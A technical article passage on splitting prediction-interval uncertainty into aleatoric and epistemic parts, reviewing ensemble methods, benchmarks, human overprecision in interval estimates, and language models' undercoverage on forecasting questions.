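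One of their simulations has few training points in the middle of the range. Dropout's 80% prediction intervals had 83% coverage, closer to the target than the bootstrap's 87%. But dropout's confidence intervals for the true curve were narrower in the gap, where they should have been wider, while the bootstrap's widened there. The classifier test might not detect this problem either, because few test cases fall in the gap and noise accounts for most of the prediction interval's width.

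They solve this by simulating outcomes, so that the truth is known. They fit one random forest to a real dataset and treat its predictions as the true means, then fit a second to the squared errors and treat its predictions as the true noise variances. They use these means and variances to generate new outcomes for the same features, refit the method being tested, and repeat this 100 times to get the coverage at each x. They summarise the results by the average squared deviation of coverage from the nominal level. The L2 version of ERT estimates the same quantity for the coverage of a single fit, whereas here the coverage is averaged over many fits.

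In a simulation based on house prices in Boston, the 80% intervals from both methods had overall coverage fairly close to 80% in most repetitions, but coverage at individual values of x was typically off by 17 to 18 points. Simulation can also check the confidence intervals for the true mean, which real outcomes can't do directly. However, the simulated data come from random forests and normal noise, so a method that does well on them may still fail on the original data. ERT uses the real outcomes and doesn't need a model of the truth, but it tests only the total width, so it can't detect errors in the noise and model estimates that cancel at every x.

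## Experiments that try to recover the two uncertainties separately

Researchers mostly simulate outcomes with known noise to check how a method divides an interval's width between noise and model error, because coverage depends only on the whole interval.

### The ensemble recipe

The usual method is to train several models that each predict a mean and a variance for every case. The average of the predicted variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of the predicted means, which grows as the models disagree, estimates the epistemic uncertainty. This is the two-term split of the predictive variance, with the fitted models used in place of the distributions that might be true.

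Suppose three models forecast tomorrow's temperature:

| Model | Predicted mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 8 |
| B | 20 | 10 |
| C | 23 | 12 |

The average variance is 10. The means average 20, and their squared distances from 20 are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. The total variance is therefore 10 + 6 = 16 and the standard deviation is 4, so a 90% interval is 20 ± 6.58 if the combined distribution is roughly normal. According to the recipe, noise accounts for 10/16 of the variance and lack of knowledge for 6/16.

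Methods differ mainly in how they produce their models. A deep ensemble trains the same network several times on the same data, starting from different random weights. The bootstrap and Monte Carlo dropout produce their models in other ways but use the same two formulas.

### How shared errors turn into noise

Models of this kind usually learn by minimising the average, over the training cases, of

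(y − m)²/(2v) + log(v)/2

where m is the predicted mean and v the predicted variance. A large v makes errors cheaper but costs something itself. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, work out which v is best. In the simplest case, the predicted means are fixed and one v applies to all cases. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

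v = average of (y − m)²

Each outcome y is the true mean μ plus noise, so the error y − m is the sum of μ − m and the noise. Squaring that sum gives (μ − m)², the squared noise and a cross term, and the cross term averages zero if the noise is unrelated to the prediction. The expected value of v is therefore

σ² + average of (μ − m)²

The second term is model error, but v includes it as if it were noise. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar result when the noise varies with x. (A model that overfits has the opposite problem. Its means follow the noise in the training data, so v comes out too small.)

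Disagreement between models doesn't reveal an error they all share. Suppose three models predict 19.9, 20 and 20.1 where the true mean is 23 and the noise has a variance of 1. The predictions differ by at most 0.2, although each is about 3 too low.

| | Recipe's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 10.0 | 1 |
| Squared model error | 0.007 | 9 |
| Total | 10.0 | 10 |

The total uncertainty is right, but the split between aleatoric and epistemic is almost exactly backwards. Errors that the models don't share can also end up in the aleatoric estimate. Each model's error raises the variance it predicts, so disagreement between the models may be counted in both parts.

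The interval in this example is 20 ± 5.20 and contains 99% of outcomes. Leaked error can also leave average coverage at exactly 90%, as with the earlier forecaster, where the standard deviation was 3 for the noise and 4 for the model error. If several models shared that error and predicted the same variance everywhere, the recipe would report noise with a standard deviation of 5, which gives a half-width of 8.22. A correct model would need a half-width of only 4.93, but someone who believed the noise estimate would see no reason to look for a better model.

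Zhang and colleagues propose a correction that estimates the noise in each training case and subtracts it. When the noise is constant, the corrected estimate still exceeds the true noise variance by the variance of the model's error across cases, so the method removes only the average error. If the model's errors average to zero because it predicts too high in some places and too low in others, the correction would achieve nothing.

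### What the disagreement leaves out

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that common estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because they omit bias and capture only part of the variance. They tested eight methods on the simulated curve from Rossellini and colleagues, which oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right.

A deep ensemble smoothed over the oscillations. On the left, its noise estimate was substantial where there was hardly any noise, and its epistemic estimate was small where its prediction was clearly wrong. As the training set grew from 50 to 500 cases, the noise estimate improved on the right but stayed too high on the left. The epistemic estimate shrank even though the fitted curve was still wrong. The next table shows averages over the test set with 500 training cases. The standard deviations are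 square roots of the reported variances, which puts them on the same scale as the bias.

| Method | Epistemic estimate (standard deviation) | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Gaussian process | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.70 | 0.12 |

The last two methods approximate the Bayesian distribution over a network's weights. A method's epistemic estimate is a poor indicator of its bias. Dropout and the Gaussian process have the same estimate, but the Gaussian process is considerably more biased. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. That advice suits the first four methods but not the last two, whose estimates are far larger than any error the experiment found.

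Waegeman had earlier argued, with Hüllermeier, that misspecification essentially disappears for very flexible learners. According to the newer paper, a large enough network can indeed represent almost any curve, but training may not find the right one. Limited data force researchers to restrain a network, for example by stopping its training early or penalising large weights. These restraints make the fitted curves smoother and more alike, which reduces disagreement between models but increases bias.

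A fitted network's predictions depend on both its training data and its random starting weights. The members of a deep ensemble share their training data, so the variance between them reflects only the starting weights. To measure both effects, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new datasets from the known curve and trained ten networks on each. With 100 training cases, the variance across all 200 networks was 0.041, while the deep ensemble's estimate was 0.007. The bootstrap ensemble did no better, with an estimate of 0.006, even though it resamples the data.

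They repeated the experiment on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, which they split into 100 separate training sets, with five networks trained on each. The variance of the predicted log duration was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the starting weights. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave an estimate of 0.0083, close to the variance from the starting weights alone. The underestimate has little effect on the prediction interval here because the noise variance was much larger, about 0.122. Using 0.0129 instead of 0.0083 would widen the interval by less than 2%.

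On the taxi data, the ensemble's noise estimate was also almost identical to the reference value. This is weak evidence that the estimate is right, because the reference was the average variance predicted by networks trained on all the trips. Any bias that persists with more data would inflate both figures.

### A benchmark with known answers

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, define the right answer differently. Their posterior risk is the expected loss of the model in use, averaged over all the true functions that remain plausible given the data. With squared error as the loss, it has three parts:

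posterior risk at x = expected noise variance + variance of the plausible true means + (average plausible mean − model's prediction)²

The last two parts together are the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the data leave three true means equally plausible, 17, 20 and 23, the noise variance is 10, and the model predicts 22. The noise contributes 10, the variance of the plausible means contributes 6, and the squared distance between their average, 20, and the prediction, 22, contributes 4. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore 10 and the total is 20.

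A definition based only on the spread of plausible means leaves out the model's faults, so it gives 6 however bad the prediction is. A definition based on the model's actual error leaves out the effect of missing data. It gives 1 if the true mean is 23, and would give 0 if the prediction happened to be exactly right, even though nobody could know that from the data. Posterior risk accounts for both the missing data and the model's faults, but it requires specifying what is plausible and how plausible each possibility is.

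Wizgall and colleagues kept the features of 13 real datasets and simulated new outcomes from known distributions over functions, using three families of functions, four noise patterns and two ways of sampling the training data. They compared 17 methods on the resulting 312 tasks. For each method, they measured the rank correlation between its uncertainty estimates and the true values across test inputs.

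The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric part and from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic part, so every method ordered cases imperfectly, and the epistemic part was harder to order. Two methods, VLGP and SNGP, did best on both. VLGP fits one Gaussian process to the mean and another to the noise. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, and its uncertainty typically grows away from the data. SNGP puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network and constrains the network's layers so that inputs that are far apart stay far apart in its internal features. A similar method without this constraint had an epistemic correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for SNGP. Without the constraint, a network can map an unfamiliar input onto the same internal features as a familiar one, and the output layer then assigns both the same uncertainty.

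The ranking of methods was fairly stable across datasets and function families. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of plausible means more closely than it followed the full epistemic uncertainty, which supports the argument that these estimates miss bias. Jiménez and colleagues say that methods that learn to predict a model's loss are robust to bias, but the only such method in the benchmark was among the two worst. It learned from only a fifth of the training data and had just one noisy squared error for each case.

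The benchmark also measured entanglement, which is how strongly a method's two estimates are correlated. Some correlation is correct, because a mean is harder to learn from noisier data. In the simulated tasks, the true noise and the spread of plausible means had an average correlation of 0.42. The table therefore shows how much each method's correlation exceeds the true one, under two definitions of epistemic uncertainty.

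| Method | Correlation of its two estimates | Excess, full epistemic uncertainty | Excess, spread of plausible means only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | +0.10 | −0.07 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.21 | +0.09 |
| Evidential neural network | 0.57 | +0.35 | +0.15 |
| Evidential tree model | 1.00 | +0.71 | +0.58 |

The evidential methods predict the parameters of a distribution over means and variances. In both, the epistemic estimate equals the aleatoric estimate divided by another predicted number. If that number hardly varies, the two estimates rank cases the same way, which is apparently what happened with the tree model. The deep ensemble's two estimates were less correlated than those of SNGP and VLGP but also less accurate, so low correlation alone does not show that a method has separated the two uncertainties.

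Rank correlation is seriously limited as a test for prediction intervals because it ignores the size of the estimates. A noise estimate ten times too large everywhere would still get a perfect score. The results therefore show which methods distinguish noisier inputs from quieter ones, but not whether either uncertainty estimate is the right size for setting an interval's width.

Wizgall and colleagues also examined a popular shortcut, which judges epistemic estimates by how well they flag unfamiliar inputs. They trained the methods on white wines and checked whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for red wines, which lie far from white ones in the data. The resulting ranking of methods closely matched the ranking from the main benchmark. When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the agreement largely disappeared and deep ensembles ranked first.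 A method's score on this test therefore depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester chooses.

### Limits of the entropy split

Classifiers predict probabilities for categories, so their uncertainty is split using entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, instead of variance. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction, the aleatoric part is the average of their separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 ICLR blog post by Kirchhof and colleagues, cites a benchmark in which the rank correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.8 to 0.999 across all twelve methods tested.

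This is partly because a finite number of models can't produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose that five models choose between two categories and that their average probability for the second is 2%. The epistemic part, which measures disagreement between the models, is largest if four models give the second category a probability of zero and the fifth gives it 10%. The total entropy is then 0.098, of which 0.065 is aleatoric and 0.033 epistemic. With this average prediction, the epistemic share can't exceed about a third for five models, but it can reach about two-thirds for twenty.

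The impossible combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty all have an aleatoric part below log(2)/N, where N is the number of models, so adding models rules out fewer combinations. Christensen and colleagues prove the exact boundary for two categories and conjecture it for more. When they trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters, larger networks made more confident predictions, which lie close to the boundary, and the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest. The boundary contributes to that fall but is not its only cause. A low epistemic share can therefore partly reflect a small number of models, and is weaker evidence than it seems of how much the classifier has left to learn. The variance-based method for numerical outcomes has no impossible combinations, because each model can combine any mean with any variance.

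### Training each estimate on its own target

Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, report a much cleaner separation for text classification and question answering. They use a fixed language model to turn each text into numbers and two separate sets of weights to turn those numbers into the two estimates, rather than deriving both estimates from the same predictions. They train the aleatoric weights to predict how much human annotators disagree about a text, or how varied the recorded answers to a question are, and the epistemic weights to predict the size of the model's errors. Neither training target affects the other set of weights.

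On five datasets, the correlation between the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. Part of the reduction came from a penalty on the correlation. Without it, the correlation on a dataset of restaurant reviews was 0.12 to 0.23, so the separate weights and targets account for most of the improvement there.

It is harder to tell whether the estimates measure the right things. On the restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.74 with annotator disagreement, compared with 0.41 for a deep ensemble. That is a real gain, but the method had trained on this kind of label and the ensemble had not. The gain for the epistemic estimate was smaller. Its correlation with actual errors was 0.33 to 0.38 across the datasets, compared with 0.26 to 0.31 for deep ensembles.

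The epistemic target also includes some ambiguity. If annotators split 60 to 40 and the recorded label is the majority's, a model that correctly predicts 60% is still 0.4 away from the label. The epistemic weights are therefore trained to include some uncertainty that no amount of data would remove. To show that the estimate responds to data, Mukherjee and colleagues report that a measure of its training signal fell by 6% when they used four times as much data. The effect is small, and the evidence is indirect.

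The experiment shows that separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is much easier with direct evidence about the noise. Annotator disagreement is such evidence because it doesn't depend on the model. Most datasets have only one outcome per case, so they contain no comparable evidence.

### Is there a true division to recover?

All these experiments depend on a correct division between the two kinds of uncertainty, and some researchers doubt that one exists. The ICLR post shows that accepted definitions contradict each other even in a very simple case. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one assigning an event probability 1 and the other probability 0. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still plausible. A third definition, based on how much training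 data lies nearby, gives no fixed answer.

Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty also conflict, and the choice affects whether reporting bias as noise is an error. As noted earlier, a common definition of epistemic uncertainty leaves out the distance between a curve and the best straight line. If that distance counts as aleatoric instead, an ensemble of lines that reports it as noise is correct. Counting it as epistemic is more useful to someone who could fit a different model. Even if the distance counts as aleatoric, the deep ensemble's noise estimate on the oscillating curve was wrong if its networks were flexible enough to follow the oscillations and only their training prevented it.

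According to the ICLR post, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) regarded the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as a choice by modellers, who use them to communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce. The post illustrates this with a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. Given only what the user has written so far, the uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible and therefore aleatoric. But another question could reduce it, so it counts as epistemic until the chatbot stops asking questions.

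Aleatoric uncertainty is relative to the features, and each reply from the user adds to them. Once the features are fixed, the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty isn't arbitrary. But someone has to choose the features, and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen are right that nothing in the data settles that choice. An interval has to allow for both kinds of uncertainty under any of these definitions, so the choice of label doesn't affect coverage.

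### Tying the division to an action

The best reply to sceptics is that separating the two uncertainties is useful when each one points to something a person could do. Mukherjee and colleagues sort cases into four groups. The system accepts its answer when both estimates are low, requests more training data when only the epistemic one is high, sends the case to a human when only the aleatoric one is high, and abstains when both are high. With a standard method, the two estimates usually agreed, so 395 of 500 test questions fell into the both-low and both-high groups. With separate estimates, each of the four groups had between 118 and 136 questions.

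That even split follows almost automatically from uncorrelated estimates, so it doesn't show that the groups are right. The accuracy figures are more informative. The model answered 83% of questions correctly in the group for human review and 66% in the group for more data, which is expected if the first group is ambiguous but familiar and the second is not. However, the standard method's two smaller groups differed similarly, at 79% and 61%. A stronger test would be to collect the extra data and check whether accuracy improved most where the epistemic estimate was high.

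People can often measure how an action affects a prediction interval without labelling the uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic. They can refit the model on half the data to see how much collecting more data might help, try a more flexible model and compare errors on held-out cases, or record another feature for a sample of cases. The label "epistemic" covers the first two remedies, but their effects can differ. In the example of the three models that all predict about 20, better data processing or a more flexible fit might remove the error even if more data of the same kind did not.

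Repeated outcomes are especially helpful because they measure the noise without a model. If two cases have the same features, half the squared difference between their outcomes equals the noise variance on average. In the three-model example, repeated outcomes would give an estimate of about 1 instead of the ensemble's 10, which would show that a better model could narrow the intervals.

Exact repeats are rare when features are continuous, but near neighbours can be used instead. In the benchmark of Wizgall and colleagues, the two most accurate methods both based their initial noise estimate on differences between the outcomes of neighbouring cases, which may have helped them. This approach works only if the true curve changes little from one observation to the next. On the left side of the oscillating curve, where observations are sparse, neighbouring outcomes differ mainly because the curve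 itself changes between them, so using their differences would again count model error as noise.

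## Ranges stated by people and language models

People can state a prediction interval from judgement alone. Psychologists study such ranges through interval elicitation, in which people name a low and a high value that they are, say, 90% sure the answer lies between. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked questions such as when the first hot air balloon flew. An answer of "between 1800 and 1850" misses, because the Montgolfier brothers' balloon flew in 1783. One miss is little evidence about a 90% range, so researchers ask many questions and measure marginal coverage, which they call the hit rate.

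### How narrow the ranges are

Moore and Healy (2008) use the term overprecision for excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. They report that people's 90% ranges contain the answer less than half the time.

Soll and Klayman found two causes. People set widths inconsistently, which lowers average coverage. But the main cause is that their ranges are too narrow on average for the accuracy of their information, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be. If errors are normal, a 90% range that narrow contains the answer 49% of the time. Inconsistency alone lowers coverage much less, since the noisy widths described earlier reduced it only to 86%.

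The hit rate also depends on how the question is asked. An essay on overprecision co-written by Matthew Mandelkern compares asking for both ends of a range at once with asking for each end separately. The Overcoming Bias post *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts first gave a realistic range and a best guess, then rated their confidence in the range. The next table gives hit rates for 80% ranges and the width each rate implies if errors are normally distributed.

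| How the question is put | Hit rate | Width as a share of the correct width |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends at once | 39% | 40% |
| Each end separately | 57% | 62% |
| Range first, then confidence in it (experts) | 68% | 78% |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable, because the last comes from different people and questions. If people had a definite 80% range in mind, asking for its ends separately should make no difference. According to *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), overconfidence almost disappears when people judge how likely a given range is to contain the answer instead of producing the range themselves. In the method in Haran's dissertation, people assign a probability to each of a set of bins covering all possible values, which reduces overprecision and sometimes eliminates it.

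Part of the problem may be that people don't understand what a 90% range is. When researchers asked people how many of their own 90% ranges contained the true value, the average answer was 6 in 10. Mandelkern infers that people are about 60% confident in the ranges they give. This can't fully explain the problem, though, because the share of ranges that contain the true value is often below 50%.

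### Allowing for noise but not for ignorance

The date of the first balloon flight is fixed, so uncertainty about it is entirely epistemic. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, studied questions that involve both kinds of uncertainty, such as the daily commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. The uncertainty is partly aleatoric because commuting times vary, and partly epistemic because few people know the exact distribution.

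In three experiments, people's stated distributions were roughly as concentrated as the real ones, so they had a fair idea of how much the outcomes vary. They knew that their knowledge was limited but didn't know how to include this in their answers, so they didn't spread their probabilities further to allow for being wrong about the distribution.

These people make the same mistake as the forecaster who left h out of the regression formula, and the less they know, the further their coverage falls. A 90% range that allows only for noise has 76% coverage if its centre is off by a normal error with the same standard deviation as the noise, 54% if the error's standard deviation is twice as large, and 40% if it is three times as large.

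This also explains a result that had seemed paradoxical. Soll and colleagues describe experiments by Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) with random devices, such as a board on which a ball bounces off pegs into one of several bins. People's distributions were wider than the true ones but still too narrow to be well calibrated. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a person's guess of the centre is typically off by 2. A well-calibrated distribution then needs a standard deviation of 2.24. If the person uses 1.5, the distribution is wider than the real spread of outcomes, but its 90% range contains the outcome only 73% of the time.

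### Too narrow everywhere or too narrow for hard questions

A low hit rate doesn't show whether someone's ranges are too narrow everywhere or mainly for hard questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, with the same standard deviations as before, 1 and 3. One person always gives ranges 40% as wide as they should be, and another gives every question a range with a half-width of 1.05.

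| Ranges | Easy | Hard | All | Easy, with ranges 2.5 times as wide | Hard, with ranges 2.5 times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the correct width | 49% | 49% | 49% | 90% | 90% |
| Same width for every question | 71% | 27% | 49% | 99% | 62% |

Both people have a hit rate of 49%. The first needs only to make every range 2.5 times as wide, but the second also has to learn which questions are hard.

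Research on expertise suggests that people adjust their ranges to what they know. According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, experts are more accurate than novices but also give narrower ranges, so they are about as overprecise as novices. But this compares people with different knowledge, and the same person may still fail to widen their ranges for harder questions.

### Economic forecasts at different horizons

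Professional forecasters can judge a forecast's difficulty in advance by how far ahead they are forecasting. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists how likely growth and inflation are to fall within various ranges. Campbell and Moore found that the forecasters were 53% confident on average but correct only 23% of the time, according to a summary in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). They found little evidence of optimism, so the forecasters' problem was mainly too much certainty. If the confidence refers to ranges centred on the forecasts and errors are normally distributed, the actual errors were about 2.5 times as large as the forecasters implied.

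Those two averages don't show how overprecision changes with the horizon. A separate analysis of the same survey, published on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, does. It found that for horizons beyond a year, forecasters' stated uncertainty neither matches their errors on average nor rises and falls with them, while for shorter horizons it does both.

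Slashdot's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* reports that, in this research, errors at longer horizons were two to four times as large as the stated uncertainty, while the economists usually overestimated their errors for forecasts less than three months ahead. (Slashdot places the large errors at two to four quarters ahead, which conflicts with the bank's own description.) If errors are normal, 90% ranges based on the stated uncertainty would have 59% coverage when errors are twice as large as stated and 32% when they are four times as large. Coverage would be above 90% for the nearest forecasts. The economists therefore adjust the width of their ranges too little for difficulty, at least between the shortest and longest horizons.

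### Seeing a question as knowable or random

A correct interval allows for both kinds of uncertainty in the same way, but people seem to treat them differently. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) tested in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* whether people give more extreme probabilities (closer to 0 or 100%) for events they see as knowable than for events they see as random. An extreme probability for a yes-or-no event is like a narrow range for a number, since both express great certainty.

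In the first study, 150 basketball fans gave probabilities for 28 games in a US college tournament and rated how knowable or random the results were. Their probabilities were 3.7 percentage points further from 50% for each additional point towards "knowable" on a seven-point scale. In the quarter of cases rated most "knowable", 16% of the probabilities were exactly 0 or 100%, compared with none in the quarter rated most "random".

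The second study covered 12 topics, and the average rating for a topic had a correlation of 0.91 with how extreme the probabilities were. Questions about the size of oceans were at one end and football matches near the other. However, some topics may simply involve more lopsided comparisons. To allow for this, Tannenbaum and colleagues also asked people to rate the strength of the two sides, and estimated a sensitivity k from

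odds that A beats B = (strength of A / strength of B)^k

With a larger k, the same difference in strength produces a more extreme probability. In the third study, people compared the temperatures of pairs of US cities, either averaged over the previous year or on an arbitrary day of that year. The estimated k was 2.17 for the yearly average and 1.53 for the single day. If someone rates one city as twice as warm as another, these values give probabilities of 82% and 74% that it had the higher temperature. At least part of the gap between these probabilities is justified, because temperatures vary more from day to day than from year to year.

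The fourth study tried to change only how people saw the question. Before answering the same weather forecasting questions, 100 students predicted a sequence of Xs and Os. Some were told to find the pattern, and others were told that the order was random. The pattern-seekers' forecasts were 2.9 points further from 50%, and their k was 1.44, compared with 0.97 for the others. But they rated the weather as only slightly more knowable (4.39 against 4.27), a difference that could easily be chance. The instructions changed the forecasts, but it is less clear that they did so by changing how the students saw the uncertainty.

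Seeing events as knowable came with more extreme probabilities, which generally had better resolution: they distinguished more clearly between events that happened and events that didn't. But they were also further from the actual frequencies, so calibration was worse.

This could help explain why overprecision is so severe in trivia questions, which people see as almost entirely knowable. Reminding people of similar cases may reduce overprecision. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked basketball fans for the probability that the Chicago Bulls would beat the Detroit Pistons on 21 March. The average answer was 72%, but only 63% when the question mentioned that the teams would also play on two other dates.

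### The hard–easy effect

Many studies find that people are more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, where they may even be underconfident. This hard–easy effect looks like a failure to adjust for difficulty, but Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argue in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that researchers have paid too little attention to statistical artefacts that can produce it.

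One artefact comes from using the same results to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. Someone who has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. On a 20-question test, they would get 14 right on average, but chance typically shifts that number by about two in either direction. If they get 12 right, the test looks hard and they look overconfident by 10 percentage points, whereas if they get 16 right, the test looks easy and they look underconfident by 10 points.

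The limits of the confidence scale have a similar effect. On a question with two options, confidence can range only from 50% to 100%. If someone answers every question in a set correctly, any confidence below 100% counts as underconfidence, and overconfidence is impossible.

A third artefact is regression to the mean. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* explains that people's estimates of their performance are never perfectly correlated with the performance itself, so errors are more likely to be underestimates when performance is extremely good and overestimates when it is extremely bad. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derives the conditions for the hard–easy effect mathematically and concludes that all types of judges show it in almost all situations. The effect is therefore poor evidence of a particular bias in people, although they may still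 be worse at judging hard questions.

Prediction intervals have the same problem if an analyst sorts them by the size of their actual errors. Suppose that, in the same mix of cases, every interval has the correct 90% half-width, which is 1.64 for easy cases and 4.93 for hard ones. The next table sorts these cases by actual error.

| Size of the actual error | Share of cases | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
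| Below 1 | 47% | 100% |
| 1 to 2 | 25% | 89% |
| 2 to 4 | 18% | 88% |
| Above 4 | 9% | 45% |

Coverage falls from 100% to 45% even though every interval is exactly correct. The large errors include the unlucky outcomes that a correct interval is expected to miss, so a fair test must measure difficulty by something known beforehand, such as the forecast horizon.

### Ranges from language models

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 language models for 90% prediction intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles, such as how large the silver supply deficit would be in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before answering.

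None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 had 73.6%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is at most about 1.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the shortfall. If errors are normal, the models' ranges were between about 53% and 76% as wide as 90% coverage required. Some human studies found ranges only 40% as wide as needed, but the questions were too different for a direct comparison. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors from the same company, so models released since then may come closer to 90%.

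The models responded to the requested confidence level, but too weakly. When the prompt didn't mention 90%, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of three models at 80%, 90% and 95%, coverage was below the requested level each time, and the shortfall grew as the level rose.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) reports an even larger shortfall on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time, and coverage often levelled off as the requested confidence rose. The paper attributes this to the models' ranges reflecting only a truncated part of the plausible values. If so, asking for more confidence can't widen a range enough, because the extreme values are missing. The paper also uses conformal prediction to bring the ranges' coverage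 to the nominal level.

Changing how a question is asked seems to help language models less than it helps people. *OpenEstimate* (2025) tested models on estimating quantities from real-world data, and their estimates were often no better than those based on a handful of real observations. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) notes that the six leading models in that study were often overconfident and that different ways of asking improved their estimates only modestly. More reasoning also made little difference in that study. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, more reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but did not consistently help GPT-5.1.

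It is less clear whether the models widen their ranges for harder questions. Qin and Andriushchenko compared the width of each range with the distance from its midpoint to the true answer, dividing both by the true answer. This relative width rose with relative error for all the models, which they interpret as a sign that the models adjust to difficulty. But the comparison sorts questions by their actual errors, and the division can create a trend by itself. If a model answered every question with a range of 50 to 150, for example, its relative width and error would be 2 and 1 when the true answer was 50, and 10 and 9 when the true answer was 10.

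| True answer | Width divided by true answer | Error divided by true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Width seems to rise with error, even though the model gives the same range every time.

Coverage also fell as the true answers got larger, from above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10 to below 65% when it was over 100,000. This comparison too sorts questions by outcome, so the very large answers will include a disproportionate number that the models underestimated. The models may also have difficulty with large numbers.

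The number of searches is a better sign of difficulty, because a model decides to search again before the outcome is known. Coverage fell from about 86% after one round of searching to 65% after five, which suggests that the ranges didn't widen enough for harder questions. However, these figures combine all 11 models, so part of the decline could be because the models with the lowest coverage searched the most. Comparing coverage across search rounds within each model would rule this out. The models also gave a median with each range, so another test could sort questions by the range's width relative to the median, which doesn't depend on the outcome.
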